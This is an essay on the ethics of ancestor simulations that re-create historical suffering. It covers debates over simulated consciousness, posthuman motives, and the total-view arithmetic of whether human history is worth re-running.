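# The Ethics of Ancestor Simulations That Re-create Historical Suffering

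## What an ancestor simulation is and when its suffering would be real

An ancestor simulation is a computer simulation of human history, or of a variant of it, that includes the minds of the people who lived through it. Suppose a civilization far more advanced than ours simulates fourteenth-century Europe, including its towns, weather and trade routes, and models the inhabitants' brains in such detail that they may think, remember and feel. When the plague arrives, simulated people develop swellings in the groin, run a fever and die within the week while their families watch, much as the original people did. Whether anyone should run such a simulation depends first on whether the simulated people are conscious.

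Nick Bostrom introduced the term "ancestor simulation" in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003) for a simulation of the entire mental history of humankind. He also allowed for variations on that history, such as a fourteenth century with different kings, and for people who merely resemble the simulators' ancestors. He used the concept in what is now called the simulation argument. A posthuman civilization, meaning one that has most of the technology physical law allows, could run an enormous number of ancestor simulations. So either almost all civilizations at our stage die out before becoming posthuman, or almost no posthuman civilizations run such simulations in any number, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in one, in which case we almost certainly do too. Bostrom points out in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025) that one can accept this argument and still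 reject the simulation hypothesis, which is the claim that we ourselves live in a simulation.

The simulation argument and the worry about simulated suffering both depend on simulated people being conscious. The philosopher Barry Dainton (2002) noticed early on, in *Innocence Lost*, that someone who thinks computers cannot be conscious may expect our descendants to run huge numbers of ancestor simulations and still feel sure of not living in one.

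### Whether a computed mind would feel anything

Bostrom assumes substrate independence, the thesis that the right computation is conscious whatever material carries it out. He needs only a weak form of it, that a machine would have experiences if it replicated the computational processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, for instance synapse by synapse. He does not need this to be a necessary truth, just a fact about our world. He also does not need the bolder claim that any program that behaves like a human being in every situation has a mind. Neurotransmitters and growth factors affect how people feel, but on this thesis they do so only by affecting the computation. If experience cannot change without a change in which synapses fire, a simulation at the level of synapses leaves out nothing the plague victims would feel.

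Bostrom assumes this premise without arguing for it, remarking that the weak form is quite widely accepted. The premise gives only a sufficient condition for conscious experience. If it holds, a synapse-by-synapse simulation of a dying woman contains someone who experiences dying, but it leaves open whether a coarser simulation would too.

David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering in all sentient life, rejects the premise in HedWeb's *Objections*, a set of replies to critics of that project. He writes that there is no evidence that simulated people would feel anything, any more than a simulated hurricane feels wet. He also argues that clever behaviour is a poor guide to feeling, since chess programs beat the world champion with no sign of an inner life, while some very stupid animals suffer horribly. The chess argument does little to weaken Bostrom's position, which doesn't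 rely on behaviour. The hurricane comparison is a stronger objection because it seems to apply to any simulation, however detailed.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, answer it by distinguishing between representing a system and sharing its causal organization, both of which are called "simulation". A climate model represents a storm because meteorologists read its numbers as pressures and wind speeds. Whether a machine has a certain causal organization does not depend on how anyone reads it. To share a brain's organization in their sense, a machine must have internal states that act on one another as the brain's do. It must also be built so that it would respond as the brain would if those states were interfered with, whether or not they ever are. A running simulation of a brain might pass this test, but a film of a brain or a wiring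 diagram stored in a file would not. A giant table that lists the right output for every input normally fails too, because it reproduces the brain's behaviour without the mechanism behind it.

Kanai and Ma conclude that if consciousness depends on that kind of organization, a machine with the same organization as a conscious brain is conscious, even if we call it a simulation. They admit that this follows almost immediately from their definitions, and they do not claim to have shown that consciousness is computational or that ordinary digital computers would have the required organization. But if they are right, the hurricane comparison alone cannot show that the simulated plague victims feel no pain, and anyone who denies their pain has to name something the machine lacks.

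When a person looks at a candle, separate parts of the brain process its colour, shape and movement, yet the person has one unified experience. Explaining how this happens is known as the binding problem. Pearce suggests that quantum-coherent states, in which many parts of a system behave as a single physical whole, may explain it. On this view, organic brains have such states, while conventional computers are mere aggregates of parts. A defender of simulated minds can reply that a conventional computer can calculate anything a quantum computer can, only far more slowly. Pearce answers that reproducing the inputs and outputs does not reproduce the feel, and that a computation spread over millennia will not feel like one that takes milliseconds.

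This position is coherent, but Pearce concedes on HedWeb that it solves the problem of consciousness only for those who take experience to be a basic ingredient of the physical world, which most scientists do not. He also concedes that none of his reasoning is decisive. The position might also do little to rule out real suffering in simulated plague victims, because a posthuman civilization could presumably build quantum computers, and Pearce raises the possibility of simulated minds that run on one.

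Dainton's more basic objection is to functionalism, the view that having a mind is just having the right causal organization. He thinks it ignores the felt quality that makes something an experience. If functionalism is false, nothing guarantees that a simulated brain is conscious. Dainton adds that if experiences are material properties of brains, the chance that silicon chips could have them too is probably remote. But he acknowledges another view that would support Bostrom. The philosopher David Chalmers has explored the idea that experiences are not physical but accompany functional organization by a law of nature. On that view, a simulation of your brain would have experiences just like yours, which is all Bostrom's weak premise requires.

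Other doubters look to the hardware. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to a system's physical cause-and-effect structure, and some of its defenders argue that an ordinary stored-program computer could match another system function for function without matching its experience. Whether the simulated villagers suffer would then depend on the machine's physical design rather than its program. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a related proposal by Milinkovic and Aru, in which consciousness may need the way biological computation is organized, with levels less cleanly separated than those of conventional digital machines, where each level hides the one beneath. Another substrate might still supply that organization, so a civilization that wanted its simulated ancestors to be conscious could perhaps build one.

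Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, write that computational functionalism has been the dominant framework for decades, but that biological naturalism, the view that only the right kind of biological system can be conscious, has been gaining ground. They find little evidence so far that any uniquely biological feature is crucial to consciousness. They also point out that one version of biological naturalism cannot be tested. On this version, replacing part of a patient's brain with a chip that processes information in exactly the same way would alter or remove some of the patient's experiences. The patient would still report the same experiences as before, so no observation could prove the change. A simulator who hopes this version is true, because it would mean that her simulated people do not suffer, could therefore never have evidence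 for it.

The ethics depend heavily on whether simulated people can be conscious. If the doubters are right, the fourteenth-century simulation has no victims, because it computes the movements of bodies and the sound of weeping without anyone feeling anything. The simulators might be open to other objections, but they could add famines or switch everything off without hurting anyone inside. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) defends a similar conclusion for AI systems. It argues that consciousness belongs to living matter, so uploading a mind would be like uploading a terrain by copying its map, and unplugging an unconscious mimic is permissible. If Bostrom's premise holds, however, a simulated fever hurts as much as the original did, even though the bacterium causing it is only code. As Dainton says, simulated experiences are real experiences in their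 own right.

Nobody can yet settle whether a simulation could be conscious, but it is a serious possibility. So far, only theories that most researchers do not hold or that no experiment could support rule it out.

### Living brains, scripted lives and shadow people

Doubts about whether computers can be conscious apply only to what Dainton calls soft simulation, in which software produces the stream of consciousness. In hard simulation, the technology works directly on a living brain. Dainton imagines people of the future with implants that control everything they see and feel, register the movements they intend to make, and cover their real memories with false ones. Someone could lie on a couch in the twenty-third century and believe himself to be a weaver in Florence with a swelling under his arm. His own neurons would produce the fear and pain, so both would be real on practically any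 theory of mind. Dainton sees little reason to think that such invasive implants would end consciousness, as a materialist might object, since they would only trigger neurons and not replace them. He also thinks a drug could do the job more crudely, by steering something like a vivid dream.

The weaver is a visitor. He has a body outside the simulation and can wake up, whereas a simulated person's mind exists only because the simulation produces it. Each visit also occupies a living brain, but there could still be a great many visits. Dainton supposes that everyone in a future population of ten billion spends one day of their life in a re-created 2002, for ten thousand generations. That makes 10¹⁴ re-created days, about fifty for every day that a real person lived that year. If people visited 1348 instead, the re-created days of plague could likewise outnumber the real ones.

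He draws further distinctions that apply to both methods. In an active simulation, people act from their own psychology and are as free as anyone is. In a passive one, the program fixes all of the subject's experiences in advance, including her decisions, so she only seems to herself to choose. A simulation may also be communal, with many subjects who affect one another, or individual, with one subject surrounded by figures that have no minds of their own. A visitor may keep his own personality or be given a new one. Dainton thinks passive lives are always individual, because even if programmers coordinated many private hallucinations, the subjects could not affect one another and so would hardly form a community.

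Bostrom's ancestor simulations are most naturally active and communal, so events in them would probably drift from the historical record unless the simulators knew the starting state almost perfectly. For example, a different sailor might carry an infection ashore, and different people would die. To reproduce the exact course of events, simulators might have to script it, and each life would then be a separate, passive stream of experience. A mother would grieve over a child who was only an image in her experience, while the child's fever, if the simulators included it, ran in a separate stream. These people would never act or interact with one another, but they would still feel all the pain.

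Simulators could also create what Bostrom calls a selective simulation, which fully simulates only a small group of people or a single person. The rest of humanity would be shadow people, simulated just well enough that the real subjects notice nothing suspicious. Bostrom's later FAQ suggests that the machine could compute shadow people only while they are dealing with someone important, or could piece their behaviour together from stored statistical patterns without producing any experience. A simulation might follow one family in Siena in full and make their neighbours shadow people. Seeing the neighbours' bodies piled on a cart would then horrify the family, but the neighbours would not have been harmed.

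Bostrom says it is unclear how much less computation shadow people would need than real people, and not even obvious that something could behave indistinguishably from a human being and lack experience. A stranger glimpsed across a square would be much easier to simulate this way than a wife of thirty years, because her husband will notice if her grief is a little off, and every improvement to the simulated wife brings her closer to having a simulated brain. A selective simulation may therefore contain more people who suffer than its builders intend.

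Bostrom used the term mind crime for serious wrong done to conscious minds that exist inside a computer, and its central case is minds that nobody meant to create. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, treats it mainly as a danger of advanced AI, because a system that tries to predict human beings well may end up with models so detailed that the models are people. Historical research is an obvious place where this could happen. A machine asked how the plague spread through a port might model the dockers' habits and fears in enough detail to create conscious dockers. They would be people even if they matched no docker who ever lived, and they could outnumber the port's real population because the machine could run many versions of each person. The entry also holds that a conscious mind almost certainly does not require simulation down to the neural level, so it could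 arise with much less detail than the synapse-level simulation Bostrom describes.

Arbital allows for minds that are conscious but have no machinery for pleasure and pain, and such minds would not suffer. A faithful copy of a medieval brain would have that machinery, because the pain is part of what the simulators set out to copy.

### What it would take

Nobody can build any of this yet. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, report that as of 2025 complete maps of a nervous system's synapses existed only for small animals such as worms and fruit flies. They add that work on mouse and human brains was still at proof of concept, and that there was no agreement on which biological details an emulation needs. By the autumn of 2026, *FPGAFly* (2026) had put a fly's wiring, some 166,700 neurons, on a single chip, and hobbyists were posting videos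 of virtual flies playing video games. Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explained that nobody had uploaded a fly and that the virtual flies were neither conscious nor in torment.

A posthuman civilization would have little trouble finding the computing power for an ancestor simulation. It would need to simulate only enough of the physical world that the inhabitants notice nothing wrong. Bostrom suggests that the simulators could leave out the interior of the Earth, represent the stars in compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail when somebody looks. If an inhabitant spotted an error, they could edit that person's memory, or go back a few seconds and rerun the simulation from there. Nearly all the remaining computing power would go to simulating the brains.

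Bostrom estimates the computation needed to simulate every human mind in history by assuming 100 billion people, 50 years of life each, and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second for each brain. He gives a total of 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, but his own factors, with 30 million seconds to the year, multiply to roughly 10³⁴ to 10³⁷. The error does not matter because a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform an estimated 10⁴² operations a second, and would complete even the larger total in about fifteen millionths of a second.

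## Whether future civilizations would choose to re-create the past

Posthuman civilizations would have enough computing power to run ancestor simulations, but somebody would still have to want to run one. Katsamakas (2023), in *Business models for the simulation hypothesis*, calls the motives for running a simulation "mainly unexplored", and even Bostrom and Dainton treat them briefly.

A simulator could want to re-create the past without wanting anyone to suffer in it. She might be satisfied with shadow people, who act out a famine without being hungry, or with a simulation that only willing visitors enter. So for each motive, the question is whether the simulator would lose anything if nobody suffered against their will.

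### What the simulations could be for

Historical research is the obvious reason to re-create the past. Dainton expects amateur and professional historians to use simulated trips to find out what life was like in a given period. A historian could experience plague fever herself this way, without harming anyone else. Rick Searle makes a similar point about the Battle of Gettysburg in *The Ethics of a Simulated Universe* (Utopia or Dystopia, 2013). An American Civil War enthusiast might want to be able to feel pain in the battle, but Searle sees no reason why the soldiers around him should have to feel the surgeon's saw.

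Historians also ask what would have happened if something had gone differently, and for that they need simulated people who react as the real ones would have. Searle judges such research by the criteria that American review committees apply to animal experiments. A study must be able to teach something new, have no adequate alternative, produce knowledge that matters to science and society, and treat the animals humanely. He thinks an ancestor simulation would probably teach something new, but doubts that it would meet any of the other criteria. A society advanced enough to run one is unlikely to learn anything vital from it about how to run itself. If researchers have to re-create a whole world, down to each inhabitant, to see how its history turns out, then either the outcome depended on accidents or they do not really understand the process.

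That last argument works well against a scientist looking for general laws, but less well against a historian, who may want to know how accidents mattered, for example whether a war would still have come if an assassin had missed. The criterion about alternatives is more important, and it depends on whether a machine can compute how a terrified crowd behaves without producing any terror. Pearce thinks posthumans who were curious about us would do this. On HedWeb he asks why they would create beings who suffer when they could model their ancestors' behaviour formally, as we model the weather. If Bostrom's doubts about shadow people are justified, however, posthumans may not be able to do so.

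Some researchers already try to simulate the past without simulating anyone who can feel. Data & Society's *Can We Run Experiments on History with AI?* describes attempts to get language models to write as if in an earlier year. Telling a model the date changes its writing surprisingly little. Models asked for the voice of the 1920s tend not to reproduce the open racism of the time, because present-day restrictions still affect what they write. We can infer little about posthuman tools from this weakness in current ones. But a historian who wanted an accurate simulation of the 1920s would object to any that left out the ugly parts.

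A more urgent purpose for such research would be to prevent disasters. Dainton imagines alien historians who rerun the years before humanity's extinction many times, varying the parameters to see how we could have averted it. White (2015) argues in *Simulation, self-extinction, and philosophy in the service of human civilization* that a civilization like ours may need large, psychologically realistic simulations to get past the danger of destroying itself. White's simulators would have little interest in replaying the past, however, and would run possible futures instead. He thinks that if we are simulated, we are probably living in one of those futures.

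Suffering is hard to leave out of this research. White says that an efficient simulation contains only the complexity its problem requires, so an experimenter studying nuclear war could presumably leave out toothache, but she would still need frightened people making decisions. White also holds, drawing on Jun Tani's work with robots, that consciousness is what it feels like to be in error, and that it arises when an agent's plan fails and must be revised. If that is right, anyone who copes realistically with a simulated catastrophe is conscious, because coping consists largely of such revisions. The theory is speculative, but a simulator who accepted it could not assume that her test subjects lacked consciousness. The method also multiplies the harm, since testing a thousand policies against a plague means starting a thousand outbreaks, including those the policies fail to stop.

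Education requires much less. Dainton expects schools to send pupils on occasional trips into the past, and Katsamakas suggests that a simulation might also be an exhibit in an advanced civilization's museum. A flight simulator teaches people to fly without anyone dying when a student crashes, and a class could likewise learn a good deal about medieval Siena from shadow people.

Entertainment, at least as people practise it now, also doesn't require anyone to suffer. Elliott (2017) points out in *Simulations and Simulacra* that historical video games are already big business. Their battles hurt no one, and Searle thinks players can kill thousands of characters without a qualm precisely because the characters have no experiences. Dainton expects the public to demand ever more lifelike simulations, but the characters would only need to seem conscious. If they turned out to be conscious, the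 company would be selling suffering that no customer had asked for. Suffering could also be the goal, though among the motives considered here this is true only of the simulators Pearce mentions who simply enjoy watching people suffer and die.

Peter Jenkins, a legal scholar, argued in *Historical Simulations* (2006) that a future society will very likely be motivated to create large numbers of completely realistic historical simulations, and will overcome any ethical and legal obstacles. When he announced the paper, he listed several motives besides historical research, including nostalgia, testing new forms of artificial intelligence and backing up civilization in dangerous times.

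Of the motives for re-creating the past, nostalgia seems to require re-creating suffering the least, because people who miss a period rarely miss its diseases. In an essay on ancestor simulations in science fiction, Snyder discusses "San Junipero", a 2016 episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which people with dementia visit a simulated seaside party town as therapy. They know it is a simulation, and some choose to stay there after they die. Snyder also observes that an ancestor simulation does not have to be accurate, since the programmer decides what to include. Dainton describes a stranger form of nostalgia, in which people who grow up knowing that they might be simulated could long for the time before anyone had thought of it. They could return only by entering a simulation of the past and forgetting what they knew. They would then feel the period's pains as if they were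 inescapable, even though they had chosen them beforehand.

The amount of suffering a test of new AI would need depends on which minds are being tested. Testers who wanted to see how a new system treats people could put it into a simulated historical society, which they would have to populate. Shadow people might fool a human visitor but not a highly capable machine, so the testers could feel pressed to simulate each mind more fully. Alternatively, the inhabitants might be the new AI. Jenkins describes us as probably "a form of artificial intelligence inhabiting one of these simulations", and minds tested this way would go through whatever hardship their world contained. The testers might not care about it, or might want to see how the minds coped.

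If Kanai and Ma are right that a stored brain file feels nothing, a backup of civilization could cause suffering only once somebody ran it. The people who made it would presumably want to restore their own society, not the fourteenth century. The wish to restore lost people is a separate motive with its own justification, and it can extend to the dead of every age.

So a civilization that could make good enough shadow people could satisfy most of these wishes without creating victims. Among the respectable motives, research into disasters is the most likely exception, and a kind civilization would also find it the hardest to give up.

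### The case that they would abstain

Pearce argues that the idea of our descendants running ancestor simulations sounds plausible only because of the name. A faithful simulation of the past would include Auschwitz, slavery and witch-burning. He says the idea no longer sounds plausible when we ask whether our descendants are likely to re-create those, even though the act is the same. If a sociopath today planned a terrorist attack and called it "running an ancestor-simulation", we would lock him up rather than give him a research grant. Because copies would take few resources to make, the simulators could also repeat each atrocity countless times.

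This redescription is accurate but selective. The same simulation would contain every wedding and every good harvest, and someone who thinks of it as giving billions of people their lives would also be describing it accurately. Nor does the argument predict what future civilizations will do, since people often act under the more comfortable of two true descriptions. Pearce himself brings up our experiments on other animals. The word "Auschwitz" will deter only simulators who accept that it applies to their project and are troubled by that.

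Pearce thinks our usual idea of intelligence is too narrow, because IQ tests leave out the ability to understand what it is like to be someone else. He regards failing to understand another creature's experience as an intellectual limitation as well as a moral one, so he argues that posthumans, having overcome humanity's intellectual limitations, will have overcome this one too. He finds it inconceivable that they would deliberately re-create the experience of being burned alive if they had any inkling of what it is like.

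The last step in Pearce's argument is the weak one. A person can know what somebody feels without caring about it, and a skilled torturer needs that knowledge. Pearce could answer that the torturer's knowledge is shallow, and that anyone who grasped the agony as fully as the victim does would want it to stop just as badly. That may be true of a mind that shares the pain, but it is less clear for one that understands the pain perfectly well and treats it as a fact about the fourteenth century. Pearce describes his own reasoning as "long on rhetorical questions and short on definitive proof", and admits that forecasting growth in compassion sounds much more naive than forecasting growth in computing power.

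He has another argument, which depends less on empathy. Unless the simulators' resources are infinite, every world they run takes the place of another they could have run. Posthumans would presumably know how to build paradises, since they would have built them for themselves. So a simulator who wants to give people lives has no reason to choose our world. This is a good argument against benefactors re-creating the past, because a paradise would serve their aims better. It doesn't apply to a historian who wants to know what happened in 1348, since she couldn't learn that by simulating a paradise.

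Gualeni (2021), in *A Theodicy for Artificial Universes*, gives the most general version of the optimistic view. His "posthuman morality hypothesis" is that a technologically advanced civilization is also likely to be morally advanced. Such a civilization would consider it a basic duty to respect the autonomy and integrity of any being with interests of its own, whatever the being was made of. Gualeni extrapolates from current trends, especially the growing philosophical literature on what we might owe to robots and other artificial beings.

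A few years of academic papers are weak evidence for such a large projection. They show that some people have begun to worry about artificial minds, but what philosophers publish can differ greatly from what people do. Gualeni also excludes evil and deranged creators by stipulation, because he finds them philosophically uninteresting and thinks they offer a hopeless way to make sense of our suffering. Those are fair reasons to limit his topic, but they aren't evidence that cruel simulators would be rare.

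Searle suggests that a society willing to create suffering on the scale of an ancestor simulation for anything short of its own survival probably lacks ethical limits in other matters too, and may destroy itself before it can run one. If so, the civilizations that last long enough to run these simulations are mostly ones that would refuse. But this filter would select for the ability to keep dangerous technologies under control. A civilization could be extremely careful with its weapons and its own citizens while giving no thought to simulated people, who cannot threaten it.

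Even if Gualeni is right about posthuman morality, posthumans might still run ancestor simulations. He describes several ways benevolent creators could produce a world like ours. They might run their first simulation without foreseeing that people would appear in it, or how much those people would suffer. They might judge that the knowledge gained would do enough good to outweigh the harm. Or they might leave a simulation running and forget about it. In the first case, they would be wrong to run another after seeing the results, so their morality would sharply reduce the number of simulations, but not to zero.

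### Why some might do it anyway

Bostrom thinks many people would certainly like to run ancestor simulations if they could afford to. He counts a civilization as interested if even some of its individuals want to run a significant number and have the means to do so. For practically no civilization to qualify, almost every civilization must decide as a whole against running them, and must also either contain no wealthy individuals who want to run them or have laws that reliably stop such individuals.

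Arguments from moral progress are about what posthumans will typically be like, but a civilization's average kindness is a poor guide to whether anyone in it will run the simulations. Suppose a civilization has ten billion citizens, and all but one in a million have lost any desire to re-create the past. Ten thousand people would still want to, and with posthuman computing power, one of them would be enough.

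A civilization would not have to be callous to re-create the past. Bostrom says it is not clear, from our standpoint, that creating a human race is immoral, since we generally think it a great good that ours exists. Dainton goes further and wonders whether it might be immoral not to create ancestor simulations if one could, since their inhabitants would be as glad to be alive as most of us are. Two careful philosophers have found this view reasonable, and a careful posthuman might too, whatever those lives turn out to be worth. *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (Saad, 2023) is meant partly to inform "benevolent actors" who must decide whether and how to develop powerful simulation technologies, so Saad evidently does not assume that good people would automatically decline.

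Future civilizations might also run such simulations for profit. Katsamakas argues that even a wealthy simulator would need an economic reason, because people try to use their resources productively no matter how much they have. An organization might first build a simulation for its own purposes, then sell access to clients, and later open it to outside developers. Rival providers could then compete for customers. Katsamakas is speculating about economies nobody has seen, but if he is right, a simulation that began as one person's hobby could come to support an industry that profits from keeping it running.

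Bostrom offers reasons why the wish to run ancestor simulations might die out even without moral improvement. Posthumans might be so much more intelligent than us that the simulations would have negligible scientific value. They might regard recreational activities as a very inefficient way of getting pleasure when they can stimulate the brain's reward centres directly. More generally, they might find many human desires silly.

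These reasons undercut some motives more than others. Great intelligence might make a simulation of human history useless to a psychologist, but it would not let a historian work out which ship carried the infection ashore if the records were lost. She could not learn this from a simulation that drifted from the record either. Easy access to pleasure removes the need for entertainment only in someone who wanted nothing else from it. As Dainton recalls, Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would supply any experiences one liked, and observed that few of us would plug in for good. A posthuman who was still like us in that respect might want to know how her ancestors lived, which she could not learn by stimulating her brain's reward centres. Bostrom himself concludes that if almost nobody runs ancestor simulations, posthuman societies must be very different from ours, with no relatively wealthy,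 independent individuals who have the full range of human desires and are free to act on them.

### Whether we can predict posthuman motives at all

One might object that these arguments treat posthumans as more capable versions of ourselves. Posthumans might simulate us for reasons we lack the concepts to state, or only as a by-product of some other project. On this view, Pearce has no basis for his confidence that they would never do so.

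Pearce accepts that he cannot rule this out, but he points out that it also weakens the case for expecting ancestor simulations. The idea of running them comes from early twenty-first-century humans, and it appeals to us because it sounds like something more advanced versions of ourselves would enjoy. If posthumans are not more advanced versions of ourselves in any sense we understand, that reason no longer applies. Running ancestor simulations is then one option in an immense range of things they could do, and its prior probability might seem vanishingly small.

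The first half of this reply is right that nobody can rely on humans' wish to run ancestor simulations while insisting that posthuman psychology is unfathomable. But the reply applies equally to the empathy argument, which also forecasts posthuman psychology. The step to a vanishingly small probability fails because it relies on posthumans having to pick one activity from a long list. A civilization that can run our whole history in a moment could do a very large part of that list.

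Whether posthumans would run ancestor simulations depends more on how much they differ from one another than on how strange their motives are to us. If their motives vary, some of them will probably run such simulations for one reason or another, but perhaps none will if all advanced minds end up wanting similar things. Those who predict near-universal abstention have to assume similar motives both across civilizations and among the individuals in each. Their opponents need only a few exceptions, but they also have to suppose that the exceptions would want something that shadow people, simulated humans without consciousness, could not provide. Otherwise there would be plenty of simulated history with nobody suffering in it. In 2003, Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's confidence roughly evenly between early extinction, general abstention and our living in a simulation.

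Evidence from history and from research on consciousness could change these estimates. History is mixed on whether concern for others grows with knowledge. Committees now review experiments on animals, yet, as Gualeni notes, people still justify intensive animal farming by weighing its benefits against the animals' interests. Research on consciousness might establish whether realistic human behaviour can occur without experience. If it can, posthumans who are merely curious could re-create the past without harming anyone. For now, it is reasonable to expect that many posthumans would refuse to re-create the worst of the past, but Pearce and Gualeni fall well short of showing that nearly all of them would in every civilization.

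The most direct evidence would come from what we do. Bostrom says that if we created our own ancestor simulations, that would count strongly against the idea that civilizations at our stage nearly always die out or abstain. If humanity instead acquired the ability and nobody used it for a thousand years, we would have the first real example of a civilization abstaining.

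## Whether a history full of suffering is worth running again

Bostrom and Dainton both doubt that an ancestor simulation would be immoral, and their case for running human history again starts from the value we place on the original. Dainton grants that human misery may be immense in total, but he writes that human happiness is too, and that most people are on balance glad that they got to exist. If simulated people would also be glad, refusing to create them might itself be immoral.

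He does not defend every simulation. A world whose inhabitants suffered only perpetual, pointless torment would be abhorrent. His defence of simulating human history depends on what that history contained, and it fails if there was too much misery or too little happiness.

Dainton argues that a life can be worth less than another and still be worth living. This is his reply to the objection that a simulated life is worth less than a real one, and that we shouldn't give others a low-grade existence we would refuse for ourselves. He also doubts that simulated lives are worth less, so long as the people living them act from their own minds and can affect one another. If nobody inside can detect that the material world is missing, he sees no reason why its absence should matter much. He says that even those who accept the objection have reason to avoid only passive simulations, which script people's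 lives.

That exception is a problem for anyone who wants to reproduce the exact course of history, because they might have to script it. Scripting a life arguably takes away the value of its love and achievements, but it doesn't make a toothache hurt any less. The more tightly simulators hold people to the historical record, the less they can appeal to the good in those people's lives to justify the simulation.

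It is also unclear how much people's gladness to have lived proves. On HedWeb, Pearce partly attributes our conviction that life is worthwhile to an inherited status quo bias, a preference for things as they are. Evolution would presumably have favoured people who clung to life whether or not their lives were good. But an evolved attitude can still be correct, as the fear of snakes often is, and it would be strange to overrule a woman of seventy who says she is glad to have lived. The bigger problem is that only people who lived long enough to form a view can give one. A child who died of measles at two never judged whether existing had been worthwhile, and there were a great many such children.

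### Adding up the lives

One way to test Dainton's claim is to score every life and add up the scores. This is roughly the method of the total view in ethics, which ranks possible worlds by the sum of wellbeing in them, regardless of who has it. A life scores above zero if it is worth living, below zero if it is bad for the person who lives it, and zero if it is neither good nor bad for them.

Bostrom uses a figure of 100 billion lives for all of human history. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the lives in a simulation of that size score +1 and the other 10% score −5. The good lives add 90 billion and the bad ones subtract 50 billion, so the total is +40 billion and running the simulation is better than not running it. If the bad lives score −10 instead, the total is −10 billion. The break-even score is −9. Two people can therefore agree about nine lives in ten and still disagree about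 whether the simulation is worth running, because one thinks the worst lives are five times as bad as an ordinary life is good and the other thinks they are ten times as bad.

Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and child mortality suggests how far off the guesses could be. According to Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019), about half of all children died before growing up, in societies as different as ancient Rome, imperial China and hunter-gatherer groups. With about 102 billion births before 1850, that means more than 50 billion children died. In the historical samples, an average of 27% of newborns died within a year. These rates are probably too low, because people often failed to record babies' deaths and small bones decay quickly.

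A life of three weeks is hard to score. Suppose 27 billion of the 100 billion simulated people die in their first year, and the illustration counted each of their lives as +1. If they score zero instead, because too little happened in their lives to make them good or bad, the total falls from +40 billion to +13 billion. If they score −1 each, because hunger or fever filled most of their time, it falls to −14 billion. The total can therefore change sign even if the scores of the slaves, soldiers and plague victims stay the same.

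The parents' scores might need revising too. Married women in one eighteenth-century Bavarian village had 5.6 children on average and saw 2.8 of them die before age fifteen. The illustration also leaves out animals. Pearce mentions a mouse tormented by a cat. A simulator who modelled animals in as much detail as people would have to count their lives as well.

A defender of the simulation can choose scores that make the total positive. If ordinary lives score +2, the total is negative only if the worst tenth average below −18. People in the past had friends, songs and festivals, and a modern reader may well underrate lives that she knows mostly through records of disasters. But a simulator who relied on the total would be basing a decision about billions of lives on scores she had made up.

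### What else the computers could run

Even if everyone accepted the total of +40 billion, it would only show that running the simulation is better than leaving the computers idle. Pearce argues that because resources are limited, every simulated world takes the place of another. In the illustration, the same computers could run 100 billion lives that all score +1, for a total of +100 billion. Choosing human history instead would lower the total by 60 billion and create 10 billion people who would have been better off never existing. The gap would be far larger if posthumans could build the paradises Pearce expects.

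He adds that we already make this distinction with illness. We care for brain-damaged and terminally ill children, but we don't set out to create more of them. Valuing the people who exist does not commit us to reproducing what afflicted them. The comparison works best when a healthy child is possible. A couple whose children would all inherit a painful disease might reasonably decide that a child of theirs would still have a good life. Simulators are rarely in that position, since they could run something better on the same machine.

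A historian who wants to learn about 1348 can't simulate a paradise instead, but she is then defending the simulation as research rather than as a gift to its inhabitants. What she learns has to be worth more than the 60 billion she gave up by not simulating a paradise, and the answer to a question about trade routes is unlikely to be worth that much. Research that would prevent the extinction of a large civilization could be, provided no less painful method would work.

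Fast computing weakens the argument from limited resources but doesn't remove it. Simulators might also say that they need not choose between human history and paradises, because a planet-sized computer could finish the history in microseconds and then run as many paradises as they liked. But those microseconds could have gone to one more paradise. And simulators with enough computing power to run everything worthwhile would still have to decide whether to add a history with 10 billion bad lives to a collection of worlds that had none.

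She could also run the history with less suffering. If she could replace the 10 billion worst-off people with unconscious shadow people, the total would rise to +90 billion. Bostrom also mentions an option he calls far-fetched, in which simulators skip parts of people's lives and give them false memories of what they would have felt. A survivor in Siena would then remember a week of plague that nobody had gone through. Leaving aside the deception, the memory would be distressing, but much less so than the plague. A simulator who could do this but chose not to would need some use for the pain itself.

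The philosopher of religion Robert Adams gives a reason to resist comparing a simulated history with a better world that could have been run instead. In *Must God Create the Best?*, Adams (1972) argues that if God made everyone other than himself, he could wrong only his own creatures by making a world that was not the best possible. The inhabitants of a better world he never made don't exist, so they have no claim against him. By the same reasoning, a simulator who runs the fourteenth century instead of a paradise does not wrong the people who would have lived in the paradise.

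That leaves the people she does create. Adams's defence covers what Grover (2003), in *This world, 'Adams worlds', and the best of all possible worlds*, discusses as "Adams worlds", where nobody has a life not worth living and nobody would have been better off in another world where they could have existed. Creating such a world involves no wrongdoing or unkindness towards its creatures, but Grover sees little independent reason to think that ours is one. A simulation containing 10 billion lives not worth living certainly isn't. Adams's argument would therefore not excuse a simulator who re-created our past, though it would excuse one who created a world that was good for everyone in it but not the best possible.

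### Whether the victims could complain

Most of the simulated people in the illustration have lives worth living, yet many of them suffer badly. One might be a weaver in Florence who has a decent life until he dies of plague at forty. He would probably want to object that his simulators should have run something kinder, but if they had run a paradise, he would not have been in it.

Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit did the most to make famous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that each of us came from one particular egg and sperm, so almost any earlier change in our parents' lives would have produced somebody else. Parfit imagines a community that uses up its natural resources, and as a result people living more than two centuries later have much worse lives. If the community had conserved its resources, different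 couples would have met, or the same couples would have conceived at different moments, and other people would have lived instead. The people who inherit the depleted world therefore owe their existence to the depletion. If their lives are worth living, the depletion has not made them worse off, yet it still seems wrong.

Adams (1979) discusses a version of this idea about a creator. Leibniz thought that each possible person exists in only one possible world, so none of us could have existed if any actual evil had been missing. If we are glad to exist, then every evil seems to benefit us, and God seems good to us in permitting them all. A simulator could tell the people she simulates something similar about the Black Death. It determined who lived to marry whom, so nearly everyone born in Europe afterward owes their existence to it.

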